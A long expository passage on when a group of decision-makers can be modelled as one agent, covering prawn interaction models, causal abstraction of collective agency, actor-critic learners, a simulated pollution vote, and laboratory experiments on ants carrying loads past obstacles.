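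Fixed local rules, such as the robots' program, are one step up from the no-change baseline, but a modeller can still choose rules that are too simple. Mann, Perna and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-scale Inference of Interaction Rules in Animal Groups Using Bayesian Model Selection*, filmed glass prawns in a ring-shaped tank and predicted when each prawn would reverse direction. They scored the models in bits (log loss with logarithms to base 2), with higher numbers being better here. A null model in which the prawns ignored one another scored −69,036. A "mean-field" model, in which each prawn responds to every other prawn wherever it is, scored −57,976. The best model in which prawns responded only to those currently nearby scored −59,102, more than 1,100 bits worse than the mean-field model.

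The recordings showed that the prawns turned mostly when a prawn facing the other way was close, although the mean-field model's score could suggest that they respond to the whole group. Mann and colleagues then gave each simulated prawn a memory of recent encounters that faded by half in about a second. The best local model with memory scored −57,963, slightly better than the mean-field model. Two prawns can move far apart in a second, which may be why the mean-field model had done so well without using distances.

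A model whose members readapt is a stronger rival still. Suppose the robots could learn, practised behind the wall overnight, and delivered the box in nine of the next ten trials. The agent-level model would have a loss of 3.25 and the old fixed rules 20.83, which is another 43 million to 1 in favour of the agent-level model. But a model in which each robot repeats whatever moves brought the box closer might have given each delivery a probability of 0.85, for a loss of 3.36. That is so close to 3.25 that the agent-level model's apparent advantage disappears.

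The most detailed model is a full simulation of the robots' motors, cameras and collisions, which the modeller runs many times to estimate the probability of arrival. In the box example, a simulation could do much better than the component-level model only by predicting which individual trials would succeed, perhaps from where the robots started. Even someone who knew the final counts and forecast 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 for the three changes would have a loss of 13.26, only 0.44 less than the component-level model.

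Some studies that model a group as one agent compare that model only with the weakest rivals, or with none. In *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, Heins (2026) studied simulated fish that slow down in the dark and follow their neighbours. No single fish estimates which way the darkness lies, but Heins modelled the whole school as one observer that infers this direction and heads towards it. The school's movements matched the predicted headings better than they matched shuffled ones. Heins did not score the school-level model against the fishes' own rules, which generated the data and would be a far harder rival. *As One and Many* fits a single-agent model to the choices of simulated groups of voters and, for brevity, compares it with no other kind of model. It acknowledges that several models can produce the same behaviour.

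### Complexity, data and computing

A model with more adjustable parts can fit more kinds of result, so a fair comparison has to account for flexibility. Orseau and colleagues and Mann and colleagues both use the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all settings of a model, with weights fixed in advance. A flexible model has to spread its weight over many settings that turn out to be wrong, which lowers its average.

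Such penalties can be hard to calculate accurately. Mann and colleagues also tried a model in which each prawn responds to its *K* nearest neighbours. In groups of six, the best value of *K* was five, which makes the model identical to the mean-field model. Spreading weight evenly over the five possible values of *K* should lower the score by at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, but the published scores differ by 138 bits. Mann and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra parameter, but most of it probably comes from the numerical approximation of the average. If so, the local model with memory's 13-bit lead over the mean-field model is too small to be reliable, but its lead of over 1,100 bits over local rules without memory is large enough.

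The comparison can also penalize a model for the length of its description. In their general theory, Orseau and colleagues give a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). The component-level model of the box leads by 13.63 in natural logarithms, or 19.7 bits. At eight bits per written character, a description three characters longer than its rival's would erase that lead. The length also depends on what the modeller counts. "The box touches the lamp" is short, but it predicts nothing without a list of the group's abilities, a map of the hall and a method for planning routes. A fixed penalty matters less as trials accumulate. If the thirty trials are typical, each further trial adds about two-thirds of a bit to the lead.

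Computing time raises the same question of what to count. Orseau and colleagues considered a version of their theory that gives less weight to slow programs. This version would not count the computation an agent description uses for route-planning, but would count all the computation used by a device that behaves identically, so almost everything would look like an agent. They suggested compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. This correction is rough, and its size could determine which model wins when the scores are close.

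A perturbation test reduces the need for these penalties. If both modellers freeze their models before the change, a model that has overfitted the old behaviour will tend to have a high loss on the new trials. Scoring new trials is also closer to measuring what we want to know. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) argues that the marginal likelihood is only loosely related to how well a trained model predicts new data, and shows that the two can be negatively correlated among neural networks.

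The modellers should still have the same recordings to learn from and similar time for tuning. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues capped fine-tuning at three days and asked the developers of the rival models to check their code. They kept the earlier result when one team sent a correction that made its model perform worse. They also reported that the deep-learning models needed far more computing without predicting better. Reporting computing time beside log loss helps readers with a practical purpose, who might reasonably choose an agent-level model that runs in a second over a slightly more accurate simulation that takes a week. The right score also depends on the purpose, as *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* stresses in its review of the dispute over gene predictions, which it considers still open.

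### Choosing the goal after seeing the result

The comparison is fair only if the modeller chooses the goal before seeing the results. After watching the box stall, a defender of the agent-level model could claim that the robots' real goal is to keep the box within reach, and that this usually means staying behind a wall. The revised model gives the box a 0.2 probability of arriving when the wall is present and keeps the other forecasts unchanged. This one change makes its total loss 13.70, equal to the component-level model's, and removes the odds of 830,000 to 1 against the agent-level model.

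An automatic search for goals has a similar effect. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target in their grid to four squares, the best behaviour scored 18.9 for reaching it. They then used an algorithm to find the goal that best fitted that behaviour, and the score rose to 35.4. The new goal, which the system had never been given, scored higher because it was narrower, covering only the nearest target squares.

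A modeller who is unsure of the goal can list the candidates before the trials and average over them, as Orseau and colleagues did with the four balloons. With *k* equally weighted candidates, this adds at most ln *k* to the total log loss, compared with naming the best candidate at the start. Four goals add at most 1.39 and a thousand add at most 6.91, so the list can be long without ruining a good model's score. A goal proposed after the trials needs to be tested on new ones. Heins selected the school model from 20 candidates using the same simulated runs that the paper uses to report its performance, and says that an independent test would need new simulations with everything fixed.

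The same caution applies to models of individual agents. Mann and colleagues thought of adding memory to their model of the prawns after watching how the prawns behaved when they met, and then scored the model with memory on recordings they already had.

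## When does treating many decision-makers as one agent predict how they respond to interventions?

Without running new trials on the real group, a modeller who trusts a detailed model of its members can test a simpler model that treats the group as one agent. The modeller makes matching changes in both models and compares their predictions. If the predictions agree for every change of interest, the simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond call a group a collective agent if a model that replaces the whole group with one rational agent is a causal abstraction of the model with all the members.

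### Two routes to one answer

Some summaries of detailed models fail this check. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Some diet experiments found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. The total is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and the paper describes LDL as harmful and HDL as protective. In a model that contains only the total, a diet that raises LDL by 20 units and a diet that raises HDL by 20 units are the same intervention, so the model can't predict their opposite effects.

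Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe a summary that works. A campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements to influence 99 voters, who fall into three groups of 33. Within a group, everyone has the same probability of responding to each advertisement. The simple model keeps only each group's total vote and the winner. One can run an advertisement in the detailed model and then add up the votes, or translate the advertisement into the simple model and run it there. Both routes must lead to the same probabilities:

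τ(P_detailed after *i*) = P_simple after ω(*i*),

where *i* is the intervention, τ summarises the outcome and ω translates the intervention.

The check succeeds only because the campaign cannot control individual votes. The simple model can set a group's total but not one vote within it, so it cannot represent someone bribing the third voter. Whether a summary is valid therefore depends on which interventions the modeller wants it to cover.

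### Members who adapt

Decision-makers may change their habits when their situation changes. To represent this, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives every variable in a causal model a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first responds to its causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which can depend on the other mechanisms.

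*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Suppose an experimenter changes this so that the cheese is on the right only 10 per cent of the time. A mouse that can learn this over repeated trials switches to the left and still finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time. A mouse that has no chance to learn keeps choosing right and finds it 30 per cent of the time. Hammond and colleagues call a change "pre-policy" if the agents can take it into account when they choose their rules, and "post-policy" if it comes too late for them to readapt.

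A rationality relation lists, for every setting of the other mechanisms, the decision rules that a rational agent with a given goal might adopt. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use a version called best response, which lists the rules with the highest expected payoff given everyone else's rules. The list can contain more than one rule. For example, a mouse with equal chances on both sides could go either way. A decision-maker counts as an agent with that goal if its rule is on the list for every setting of the other mechanisms.

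A constant goal fits any rule, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial if it responds differently to the same observations under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The mouse that learns is non-trivial because it goes right in one situation and left in the other.

By a similar standard, Kenton and colleagues conclude that an installed thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. A designer who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together do adapt. They draw the same distinction between a trained AI program with fixed rules and the training process that produced it.

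MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, but Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. The objection also applies to Jørgensen and colleagues, who start from a given division into ordinary variables and mechanisms. In practice, an experiment with repeated rounds can count a change as a change to a mechanism if it stays in place long enough that the members could learn about it.

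For a group, the two routes must give the same equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of decision rules in which each member's rule is a rational response to all the others. The modeller changes some mechanisms in the detailed model, finds its equilibria and summarises the behaviour they produce. That summary must match the equilibria of the simple model after the translated change. The abstraction is "strong" if every setting of the simple model's mechanisms also corresponds to a possible change in the detailed model.

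### An actor and a critic

Actor-critic programs are a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They have two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor that takes the action with the highest prediction. In the one-step version that Jørgensen and colleagues analyse, the critic's only objective is to predict accurately and the actor's is to get a high prediction from the critic, so neither has the reward itself as its objective.

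Let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be the chances of reaching state 1 after actions 0 and 1, and let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the average rewards in states 0 and 1. For action *a*, an accurate critic predicts

*q*(*a*) = (1 − *s*ₐ)*r*₀ + *s*ₐ*r*₁,

and the actor takes action 1 if *q*(1) is at least as large as *q*(0).

Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, action 1 leads to it with probability 0.8, and only state 1 gives a reward, which is 1. The critic predicts 0.2 for action 0 and 0.8 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. If an experimenter swaps the rewards so that only state 0 gives one, the predictions become 0.8 and 0.2, and the actor takes action 0. The pair's average reward is 0.8 both before and after the swap, and a single reward-maximising agent would have made the same choices. The choices match for any probabilities and rewards because *q*(*a*) is also the average reward from action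 *a*, so the actor makes the same comparison as a reward-maximiser.

This proof resolved a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues had described. Actor-critic programs steer towards high-reward states, but a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state, since the critic's objective is just to predict well. Kenton and colleagues proposed a second diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent with the reward as its goal, and Jørgensen and colleagues showed why that diagram is valid.

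The actor and critic act as one agent only if the critic can relearn. Suppose an engineer freezes the critic after it has learned the original rewards, and the experimenter then swaps the two states' rewards. The critic still predicts 0.2 for action 0 and 0.8 for action 1, so the actor still takes action 1. That action leads to state 1 80 per cent of the time, and state 1 now gives no reward, so the average reward falls to 0.2. The one-agent model predicts action 0 and a reward of 0.8. Telling the actor about the swap wouldn't change its choice, because its objective is the critic's prediction. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction between pre-policy and post-policy changes to mixed cases like this, where each agent takes into account only the changes it can see.

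If the engineer freezes the actor on action 1 instead, the pair also earns 0.2 after the swap, but the one-agent model predicts this correctly once the modeller fixes the single agent's action at 1. The proof covers interventions on the actor, the states and the rewards. It includes no translation for interventions on the critic, so the frozen critic is not a counterexample to it. A modeller could translate "critic frozen" as "action fixed at 1" and get the right prediction, but that prediction would follow from the fixed action and not from the agent's goal.

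### Five countries vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated a case in which exact agreement is not guaranteed. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, between 99 and 412 in each, vote on how much to pollute. If country *c* chooses the level *q*_c and the five levels add up to *Q*, citizen *i* of that country has the utility

*U*_ci = *a*_ci *q*_c − *b*_ci *q*_c² − *d*_ci *Q*².

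The first term is the benefit from the country's own pollution, the second is a cost that grows faster than the benefit, and the third is the harm from pollution worldwide. Each citizen's *a* starts between 0.35 and 0.65, and an intervention such as a tax or a campaign lowers it by up to 0.1. In the component-level model, the outcome is an equilibrium among all 1,000 citizens.

The agent-level model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form:

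*U*_c = *A*_c *q*_c − *B*_c *q*_c² − *D*_c *Q*².

Each country chooses its best level, taking the others' levels as given. Setting the derivative to zero, and then adding up over the countries, gives

*q*_c = *A*_c/(2*B*_c) − (*D*_c/*B*_c)*Q*  and  *Q* = ½ Σ(*A*_c/*B*_c) / (1 + Σ(*D*_c/*B*_c)).

Suppose every citizen's parameters are in the middle of their ranges and each country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. Total pollution is then 8.33, of which the largest country contributes 3.43. If a tax lowers *a* by 0.05 for everyone in the largest country, its pollution falls to 2.69. The other four countries respond by raising their combined pollution from 4.90 to 5.30, because an extra unit does less harm when the total is lower.

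The last step is to translate 1,000 individual taxes into changes in five national goals. Jørgensen and colleagues learned this translation from data, building on *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), which had found that simplified models work better when trained on interventions as well as on undisturbed behaviour. They first estimated *D*_c/*B*_c for each country from ten interventions that did not target its own citizens. They then trained a neural network to map the 1,000 individual changes to *A*_c/*B*_c for every country, using 1,000 random interventions for training and 500 new ones for testing. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that would occur without intervention. The errors below are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

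| Voting system | Model error | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under VCG, citizens report their own parameters, and payments make honest reporting their best strategy. The country then chooses the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. The citizens' utilities add up to exactly the country's formula, so the one-agent description is correct by construction, and the error of 0.062 comes from imperfect learning.

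Median voting is the more informative case because the median vote is not guaranteed to behave like the choice of one agent with this kind of utility. Even so, the model's error was 0.142, less than 2 per cent of the total pollution in the mid-range example.

In the third system, a randomly drawn citizen, the dictator, decides for each country. Each country then behaves exactly like an agent with its dictator's utility, but no fixed goal predicts its choices from one draw to the next. The network had no information about the draw, which affects pollution far more than the taxes do, so even the baseline's error was almost four times as large as under the other two systems. A citizen-by-citizen model without that information would also have made large errors.

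### What the learned translation can hide

The successes under VCG and median voting were measured only against a no-change baseline, which a model can beat just by learning that taxed countries pollute less. Jørgensen and colleagues did not test a network that predicts the five pollution levels directly, without using goals, which would have been much harder to beat.

That comparison matters because the country utilities rule out very little by themselves. For any five pollution levels, setting

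*A*_c/*B*_c = 2(*q*_c + (*D*_c/*B*_c)*Q*)

makes those levels an equilibrium. The network can therefore produce any prediction at all by choosing suitable goals, and its layers contain about 260,000 adjustable weights with which to do so.

The network also receives the changes to every citizen in every country, so it can give one country a new goal when a tax falls only on another country's citizens. If a country acts like an agent with its own goal, foreign taxes should affect it only through total pollution *Q*. A stricter experiment would give each country a separate network that receives only its own citizens' taxes, so that the equilibrium formula would have to account for all the effects of foreign taxes.

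Beckers and Halpern warned that choosing the translation of interventions separately can hide real differences between two models. In research on the inner workings of neural networks, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched untrained language models to an algorithm for a grammatical task that the models could not perform. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even linear translations, which are much less flexible, can combine causally unrelated features to imitate a variable in the proposed algorithm.

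The voting result is not empty in this way, because the translation was tested on 500 interventions that were not used to train the network. But all 500 came from the same random process as the training interventions and affected the same citizens in the same countries. A transfer test would use interventions generated by a different process.

Under median voting, for example, if three citizens want pollution levels of 2, 4 and 6, a tax that lowers the first citizen's preferred level to 1 leaves the median at 4. In the training data, the size of a citizen's tax was unrelated to how much pollution the citizen wanted, so heavier taxes in a country generally went with a lower median. If a new tax fell only on citizens who already want little pollution, the trained network would probably predict a lower median, while the citizen-level model would correctly predict no change.

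Researchers could also impose taxes larger than 0.1, or make worldwide pollution more harmful, which would alter *D*_c/*B*_c, a ratio the country model keeps fixed. Replacing the citizens would be an even harder test, because the network has learned separate weights for each of the original 1,000. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025) provide a way to score such tests. They define a model's error over a chosen set of environments and interventions, and train the translation to reduce error in the worst of those environments. Most earlier methods assumed a single fixed environment.

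Even then, the comparison would favor the citizen-level model, because it generated the data and the country model can at best equal it. Jørgensen and colleagues present the country model as a substitute for when the detailed model is slow or unavailable. To test which type of model transfers better, a researcher would have to hide the citizens' true preferences and fit both models to the same records.

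### Two agents with the same goal

Members who share a goal do not necessarily act as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give a counterexample in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff. They get 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 and 1. Two separate agents can also settle on 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The abstraction fails because the two-agent model has two equilibria and the one-agent model has only one.

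Kenton and colleagues applied their procedure for finding agents to a person and a robot with the same utility, and it assigned all the decisions to one agent. They identified this as an error that arises because the case breaks one of the procedure's assumptions.

The counterexample also suggests a perturbation test that a group could fail even with unlimited time to relearn. Suppose the payoff when both agents choose 1 is initially 0.5, and they settle on both choosing 0, for a payoff of 1. An experimenter then raises the payoff for both choosing 1 to 2. A single agent controlling both choices would switch. Two agents that each take the other's choice as given would keep choosing 0, because switching alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. Unlike the frozen critic, they would fail even though they can adapt.

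If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1, and the one-agent model becomes a valid abstraction. Jørgensen and colleagues call this reasoning first-mover rationality. Whether the pair acts as one agent therefore depends on how its members expect each other to respond, as well as on what they want. The framework describes only equilibria, so it cannot predict which of the two outcomes a real pair will reach or how long that will take.

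### Parts that never respond

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups cannot be non-trivial agents. Their theorem applies to a strong abstraction in which one decision-maker in the simple model stands for the group. That decision-maker is not a non-trivial agent if each member keeps the same decision rule whatever happens to the other mechanisms, and if the summary of the group's inputs (the variables that directly influence its decision) loses no information.

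The proof compares any two situations in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each situation corresponds to a change one could make in the detailed model. The members keep their rules, so they respond to any given input in the same way in both situations. The summary keeps different inputs distinct, so the group's summarised response to each input is also the same in both. A non-trivial agent would have to respond differently in at least one pair of situations, so the group does not qualify as one.

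An example shows why the condition about information is necessary. Suppose a robot always turns right at a red lamp and left at a green one, but the summary records only that a lamp is on. If an experimenter changes the lamps from 90 per cent red to 90 per cent green, the summary will show mostly left turns instead of mostly right turns. The robot will seem to have adopted a new rule, although its program has not changed.

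The theorem would be useful for ruling out unwanted cooperation, for instance among AI programs that are supposed to criticise one another, one of the applications Jørgensen and colleagues propose. But it applies only to exact abstractions and to members that never adapt, and many AI programs adapt to one another. Its converse does not hold, since the two agents with a shared goal both respond to changes and can still fail to act as one agent.

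The ten box-pushing robots run a fixed program, so they can't be a non-trivial agent under a lossless summary of what they detect. The same is true of the simulated robots with the stand-in rule, which got the box round a corner without changing their program. A group can therefore pass a perturbation test of whether it reaches its goal without being a non-trivial agent in this sense. If the system also includes an engineer who rewrites the program whenever the robots get stuck, not all of its parts keep fixed rules, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the system is a non-trivial agent.

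## What happens when a group carrying a load meets an obstacle?

Longhorn crazy ants (*Paratrechina longicornis*) carry large pieces of food home in teams. *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals* describes a team moving an item about 350 times as heavy as one ant. The ants are about 3 millimetres long and can walk through gaps that stop the load, so the best route for an ant may be a dead end for the load. Ofer Feinerman's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute in Israel has designed a series of obstacles that make use of this difference. For each obstacle, one can compare an agent-level model, whose goal is "the load at the nest", against models of how individual ants pull and leave scent marks. All the ant experiments come from this one laboratory and use this one species, so they can't show how common the results are among other animals.

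### The carriers' rules

In the laboratory's basic model, an ant that has just taken hold of the load knows the way to the nest and pulls in that direction. After about ten seconds it loses its bearings and becomes a follower. A follower either pulls the load or lifts it to reduce friction, depending on the forces it feels. Ron, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2018), in *Bi-stability in cooperative transport by ants in the presence of obstacles*, give the rates at which a follower switches between the two:

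lifting to pulling: *k*e^(*f*/*F*)  and  pulling to lifting: *k*e^(−*f*/*F*).

Here *k* is the basic switching rate, and *f* is the component of the team's combined pull in the direction this follower can pull. *F* sets how strong *f* must be before followers respond to it.

In the simulations that Ron and colleagues compared with real ants, one ant's pull is a tenth of *F*. When the team's net pull equals that of ten ants, a follower at the front spends 88 per cent of its time pulling, and a follower at the back spends 12 per cent. When the net pull equals that of only three ants, the figures are 65 and 35 per cent. Under these rules, none of which is about getting round obstacles, a large team tends to keep moving the way it is already going, while a small team easily loses its direction.

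### Random labyrinths

Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020), in *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, scattered small cubes at random over a board 70 centimetres long, making a new maze for each trial. They placed a 2-centimetre-wide ring that smelled of cat food at the end farthest from the nest and gave the ants eight minutes to bring it to the other end. Without cubes, the ants took less than a minute and a half on average. The ants solved mazes in which the cubes kept the ring out of up to 55 per cent of the board. At about 60 per cent, the cubes join into long barriers and far fewer mazes have any solution.

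The ants failed more often as the cubes became denser, even where a route existed. This contradicts an agent-level model that assumes the ants can find any open route, because that model predicts success in every solvable maze. However, whether some of these trials count as failures depends on how one defines the goal. When the ring was badly stuck, the ants sometimes carried it over the top of the cubes. Gelblum and colleagues counted those trials as unsuccessful, but a modeller whose goal was "the load at the nest" would count climbing as another route.

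Gelblum and colleagues compared the ants with a "pinball" model, in which a ring falls through an array of square pegs. The ants' attraction to the nest takes the place of gravity, and random jolts represent the irregularity of their movement. The researchers fitted the model's three free parameters to the ants' movement on an empty board, then kept those values and ran the model 200 times through each of 68 mazes recorded in the experiments, which makes this a transfer test. The model did about as well as the ants in sparse mazes, where both rolled round single cubes. In mazes with more cubes it did worse than the ants, because the cubes formed traps that the ring could leave only by moving away from the nest.

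A second version of the model could sense its surroundings. If the ring had moved less than 2 millimetres towards the nest in three seconds, the model steered it for about four and a half seconds towards a point on the obstacle's edge that would help it get round. That point had to be within 10 centimetres, a distance the researchers had obtained separately by filming a load stuck in a wedge and finding about 99 per cent of the nearby ants within that range. The second version did almost as well as the ants over whole mazes. Shorter sensing ranges made it worse, and longer ones did not improve it. Jolting the stuck ring harder or sending it in a random new direction was not enough to match the ants.

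The sample sizes that Gelblum and colleagues give for traps of seven depths imply the following escape rates.

| Traps | Ants | Pinball model | Pinball model with sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three shallowest groups | 178 of 178 | 93% | 98% |
| Middle group | 21 of 22 | 41% | 99% |
| Three deepest groups | 19 of 28 | 14% | 87% |

The model with sensing behaves much more like the ants, although it seems to escape the deepest traps more often than they do. The ants met only 28 such traps, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

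Neither version of the pinball model contains individual ants. The version with sensing treats the whole team as one body that heads for the nest and can detect a way round within 10 centimetres, which makes it close to an agent-level model with a short list of abilities. Its success suggests that the goal model went wrong in the labyrinths by assuming that the team could find any route, however far away. But the evidence for the team's abilities came from studying individual ants. Ants that are not carrying explore around the load, and some then take hold of it and steer. When the researchers kept ants from entering a trap by other routes, the team explored less of the trap. Feinerman told CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, that collective motion rolls loads past rocks but would leave them in dead ends without the knowledge of individual ants.

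Gelblum and colleagues also showed why a sensing range of only ten centimetres can be enough for a journey of several metres. In a random maze that is not too dense, the probability of meeting an obstacle falls exponentially with its size. If the probability that an obstacle at a given place is wider than *w* is e^(−*w*/*c*), for some constant *c*, then a walker taking *d* steps meets about *d*e^(−*w*/*c*) such obstacles, which is less than one when *w* is greater than *c* ln *d*. The sensing range therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the distance. In simulations on very large grids, a walker with such a range crossed more than 200 times as fast as the best random walk with a bias towards the goal.

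These ants forage over about 10 metres, or 1,000 one-centimetre steps, and the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10. Gelblum and colleagues point out that this matches the measured range of 10 centimetres, but they do not present it as a precise prediction. The theory does not specify the constant *c*, so it supports only the order of magnitude. It also applies to random mazes, where deep traps are rare, but an experimenter can easily build a maze with a deep trap.

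### A wall with a slit

Ron and colleagues put ants and a ring inside a closed frame whose only opening, 0.5 centimetres wide, faced the nest and was large enough for ants but too small for the ring. They used rings with radii of 0.5, 1 and 2 centimetres and ran five trials of about an hour with each size. The goal model predicts only that the load will not reach the nest. The component-level model also predicts what the load will do while it is trapped.

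Newly attached ants pull the load towards the slit, so their pull reverses direction whenever the load slides past it. The followers pull in the direction the load is already moving. If enough followers are pulling when the load reaches the slit, it continues along the wall, slows down some distance away, and returns. Otherwise it loses speed and settles near the slit. The model therefore has two modes of motion, swinging back and forth along the wall and hovering at the slit, and chance variations in the ants' pull can switch the load between them. Large loads have more carriers and should mostly swing, while small ones should also hover.

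The ants behaved as the model predicted. The largest ring swung along the wall with a fairly regular period. The distribution of the smallest ring's velocity along the wall had a peak at zero as well as peaks for movement in each direction, as expected if the load sometimes swings and sometimes hovers.

The durations fit less well. The smallest ring hovered for 5.1 seconds at a time on average, compared with 6.8 seconds in the simulation. Ron and colleagues called these durations similar, but they counted only episodes longer than four seconds, so both averages had to be above four. If the durations are exponentially distributed, as they appear to be, this threshold should be subtracted before comparing the averages. That leaves 1.1 and 2.8 seconds, which differ by a factor of about two and a half. The periods of swinging differ far more, lasting 250 seconds on average in the experiments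 and 56,000 seconds, or more than 15 hours, in the simulation. An hour-long trial could not have recorded a 15-hour episode, but ants that switched as rarely as the simulated ones would hardly ever have switched during the trials. The model correctly predicted the two modes and the effect of size, but not how often small teams switch between the modes.

*Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) compares its model of the carriers with one in which every ant knows the direction of the nest and the load moves according to their average effort. The second model cannot explain the swinging, which requires some ants to pull towards the nest while others go along with the current motion. Giving every ant the colony's goal therefore made the prediction worse and removed a useful behaviour, because a load that swings far enough along a wall with open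 ends will get round it.

### Scent marks that lead to a dead end

Ants that accompany a load also leave scent marks, which evaporate quickly. Fonio, Heyman and colleagues (2016), in *A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information*, identified each mark by the ant's brief stop to touch the ground with the tip of its abdomen. The ants made about 1.4 marks a second near the load, mostly in trails of less than 10 centimetres towards the nest. When the researchers moved a load and its carriers to a clean sheet, where the ants had no information about the nest's direction, the rate fell to 0.001 marks a second. The carrying team usually followed the marks but often strayed from them.

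The paper's model is a walker that follows the local mark with a fixed probability and otherwise moves at random. If most marks are right, its travel time grows in proportion to distance. A walker that always followed the marks could get stuck forever at a misleading one, while one that ignored them would not benefit from the correct ones. Any probability between about 0.5 and 0.9 works well over a wide range of conditions. But in a large area where every mark is misleading, the model's escape time grows exponentially with distance.

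A simplified version shows how quickly the two cases diverge. Suppose the load starts at a slit in a wall and moves in steps of 7 centimetres, going with the marks 80 per cent of the time and against them 20 per cent. Its first step always takes it away from the slit. If *h*ₙ is the average number of steps it needs to get from *n* steps away to *n* + 1, and *p* is the probability of moving outwards, then

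*h*ₙ = 1/*p* + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*h*ₙ₋₁, with *h*₀ = 1.

When the marks lead outwards along the wall, *p* is 0.8 and the load takes an average of about 6 steps to get 28 centimetres from the slit. When the marks all lead back to the slit, *p* is 0.2 and the load takes an average of 220 steps. In this second case, each further 7 centimetres takes about four times as long as the one before.

Fonio and colleagues tested this prediction with an 80-centimetre wall that had a 5-millimetre slit at its centre. In the open version, ants could walk through the slit or round either end, and they left marks in both directions along the wall. The average time the load took to reach a given distance from the slit grew in proportion to that distance. In the enclosed version, the researchers blocked the routes round the ends, so ants could pass only through the slit, and almost all the marks led there. The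 average time then grew exponentially with distance, as the model had predicted.

They also compared the results from the open and enclosed walls numerically. At the open wall, the load turned against the marks about 17 times in 636 centimetres of travel over 15 trials, or about once every 37.5 centimetres. The model relates this rate to the steepness of the exponential curve at the enclosed wall. The rate and the steepness agree if the load moves in straight stretches of 7 centimetres and follows the marks 80 per cent of the time. An earlier study had measured stretches of about 10 centimetres. Because the researchers derived the 7 centimetres and the 80 per cent from this comparison, the agreement shows that the model is consistent with both sets of trials, but it is a weaker test than predicting the curve's shape.

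The goal model and the model of following marks both correctly predict that the load will get round the open wall, so this result does not show which model is better. At the enclosed wall, the goal model makes no definite prediction about how the load will move. A group looking for another exit could sweep left and right, doubling the distance each time, and reach any point on the wall after travelling at most about nine times that point's distance from the slit. A group that knew the slit was the only exit would have no reason to leave it. Neither assumption leads to an exponential curve.

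The curve does not show which model of the individual ants is correct, though. In Ron and colleagues' model, the followers can't sense the marks, and newly attached ants supply the pull towards the slit. Random changes in the ants' pulling then produce the same exponential pattern. An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by wiping away or adding marks while keeping the number of newly attached ants the same.

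### The same puzzle for ants and people

The load could not get through the enclosed wall, so the ants could not have succeeded. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave both ants and people a puzzle that always had a solution. They had to move a T-shaped load through two narrow doorways. The obvious move, putting the long end of the T through the first door, is wrong, and the solution requires a particular sequence of turns. The ants' nest lay beyond the second door. Scent marks were almost useless here, so the ants had to coordinate mainly through the forces they felt.

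The ants worked alone, in groups of about seven, or in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine (as IFLScience reports), or in groups of 26, with the puzzle and load scaled to match. Some human groups could talk freely. Others wore masks and glasses and could not speak or gesture, so they communicated only by pulling on handles that measured force. The researchers recorded how often the ants and people succeeded in each condition, how far the load travelled and how many attempts it took.

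Giancotti's *My Notes on*, a commentary that quotes the paper at length, gives approximate success rates. Very few single ants solved the puzzle. Groups of about seven solved it about half the time, and groups of about 80 always solved it eventually. Among people, about 60 per cent of individuals solved it in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with about 17 per cent of silent groups and 75 per cent of groups that could talk. People did better than ants on average, but the best ant groups did better than the worst human groups.

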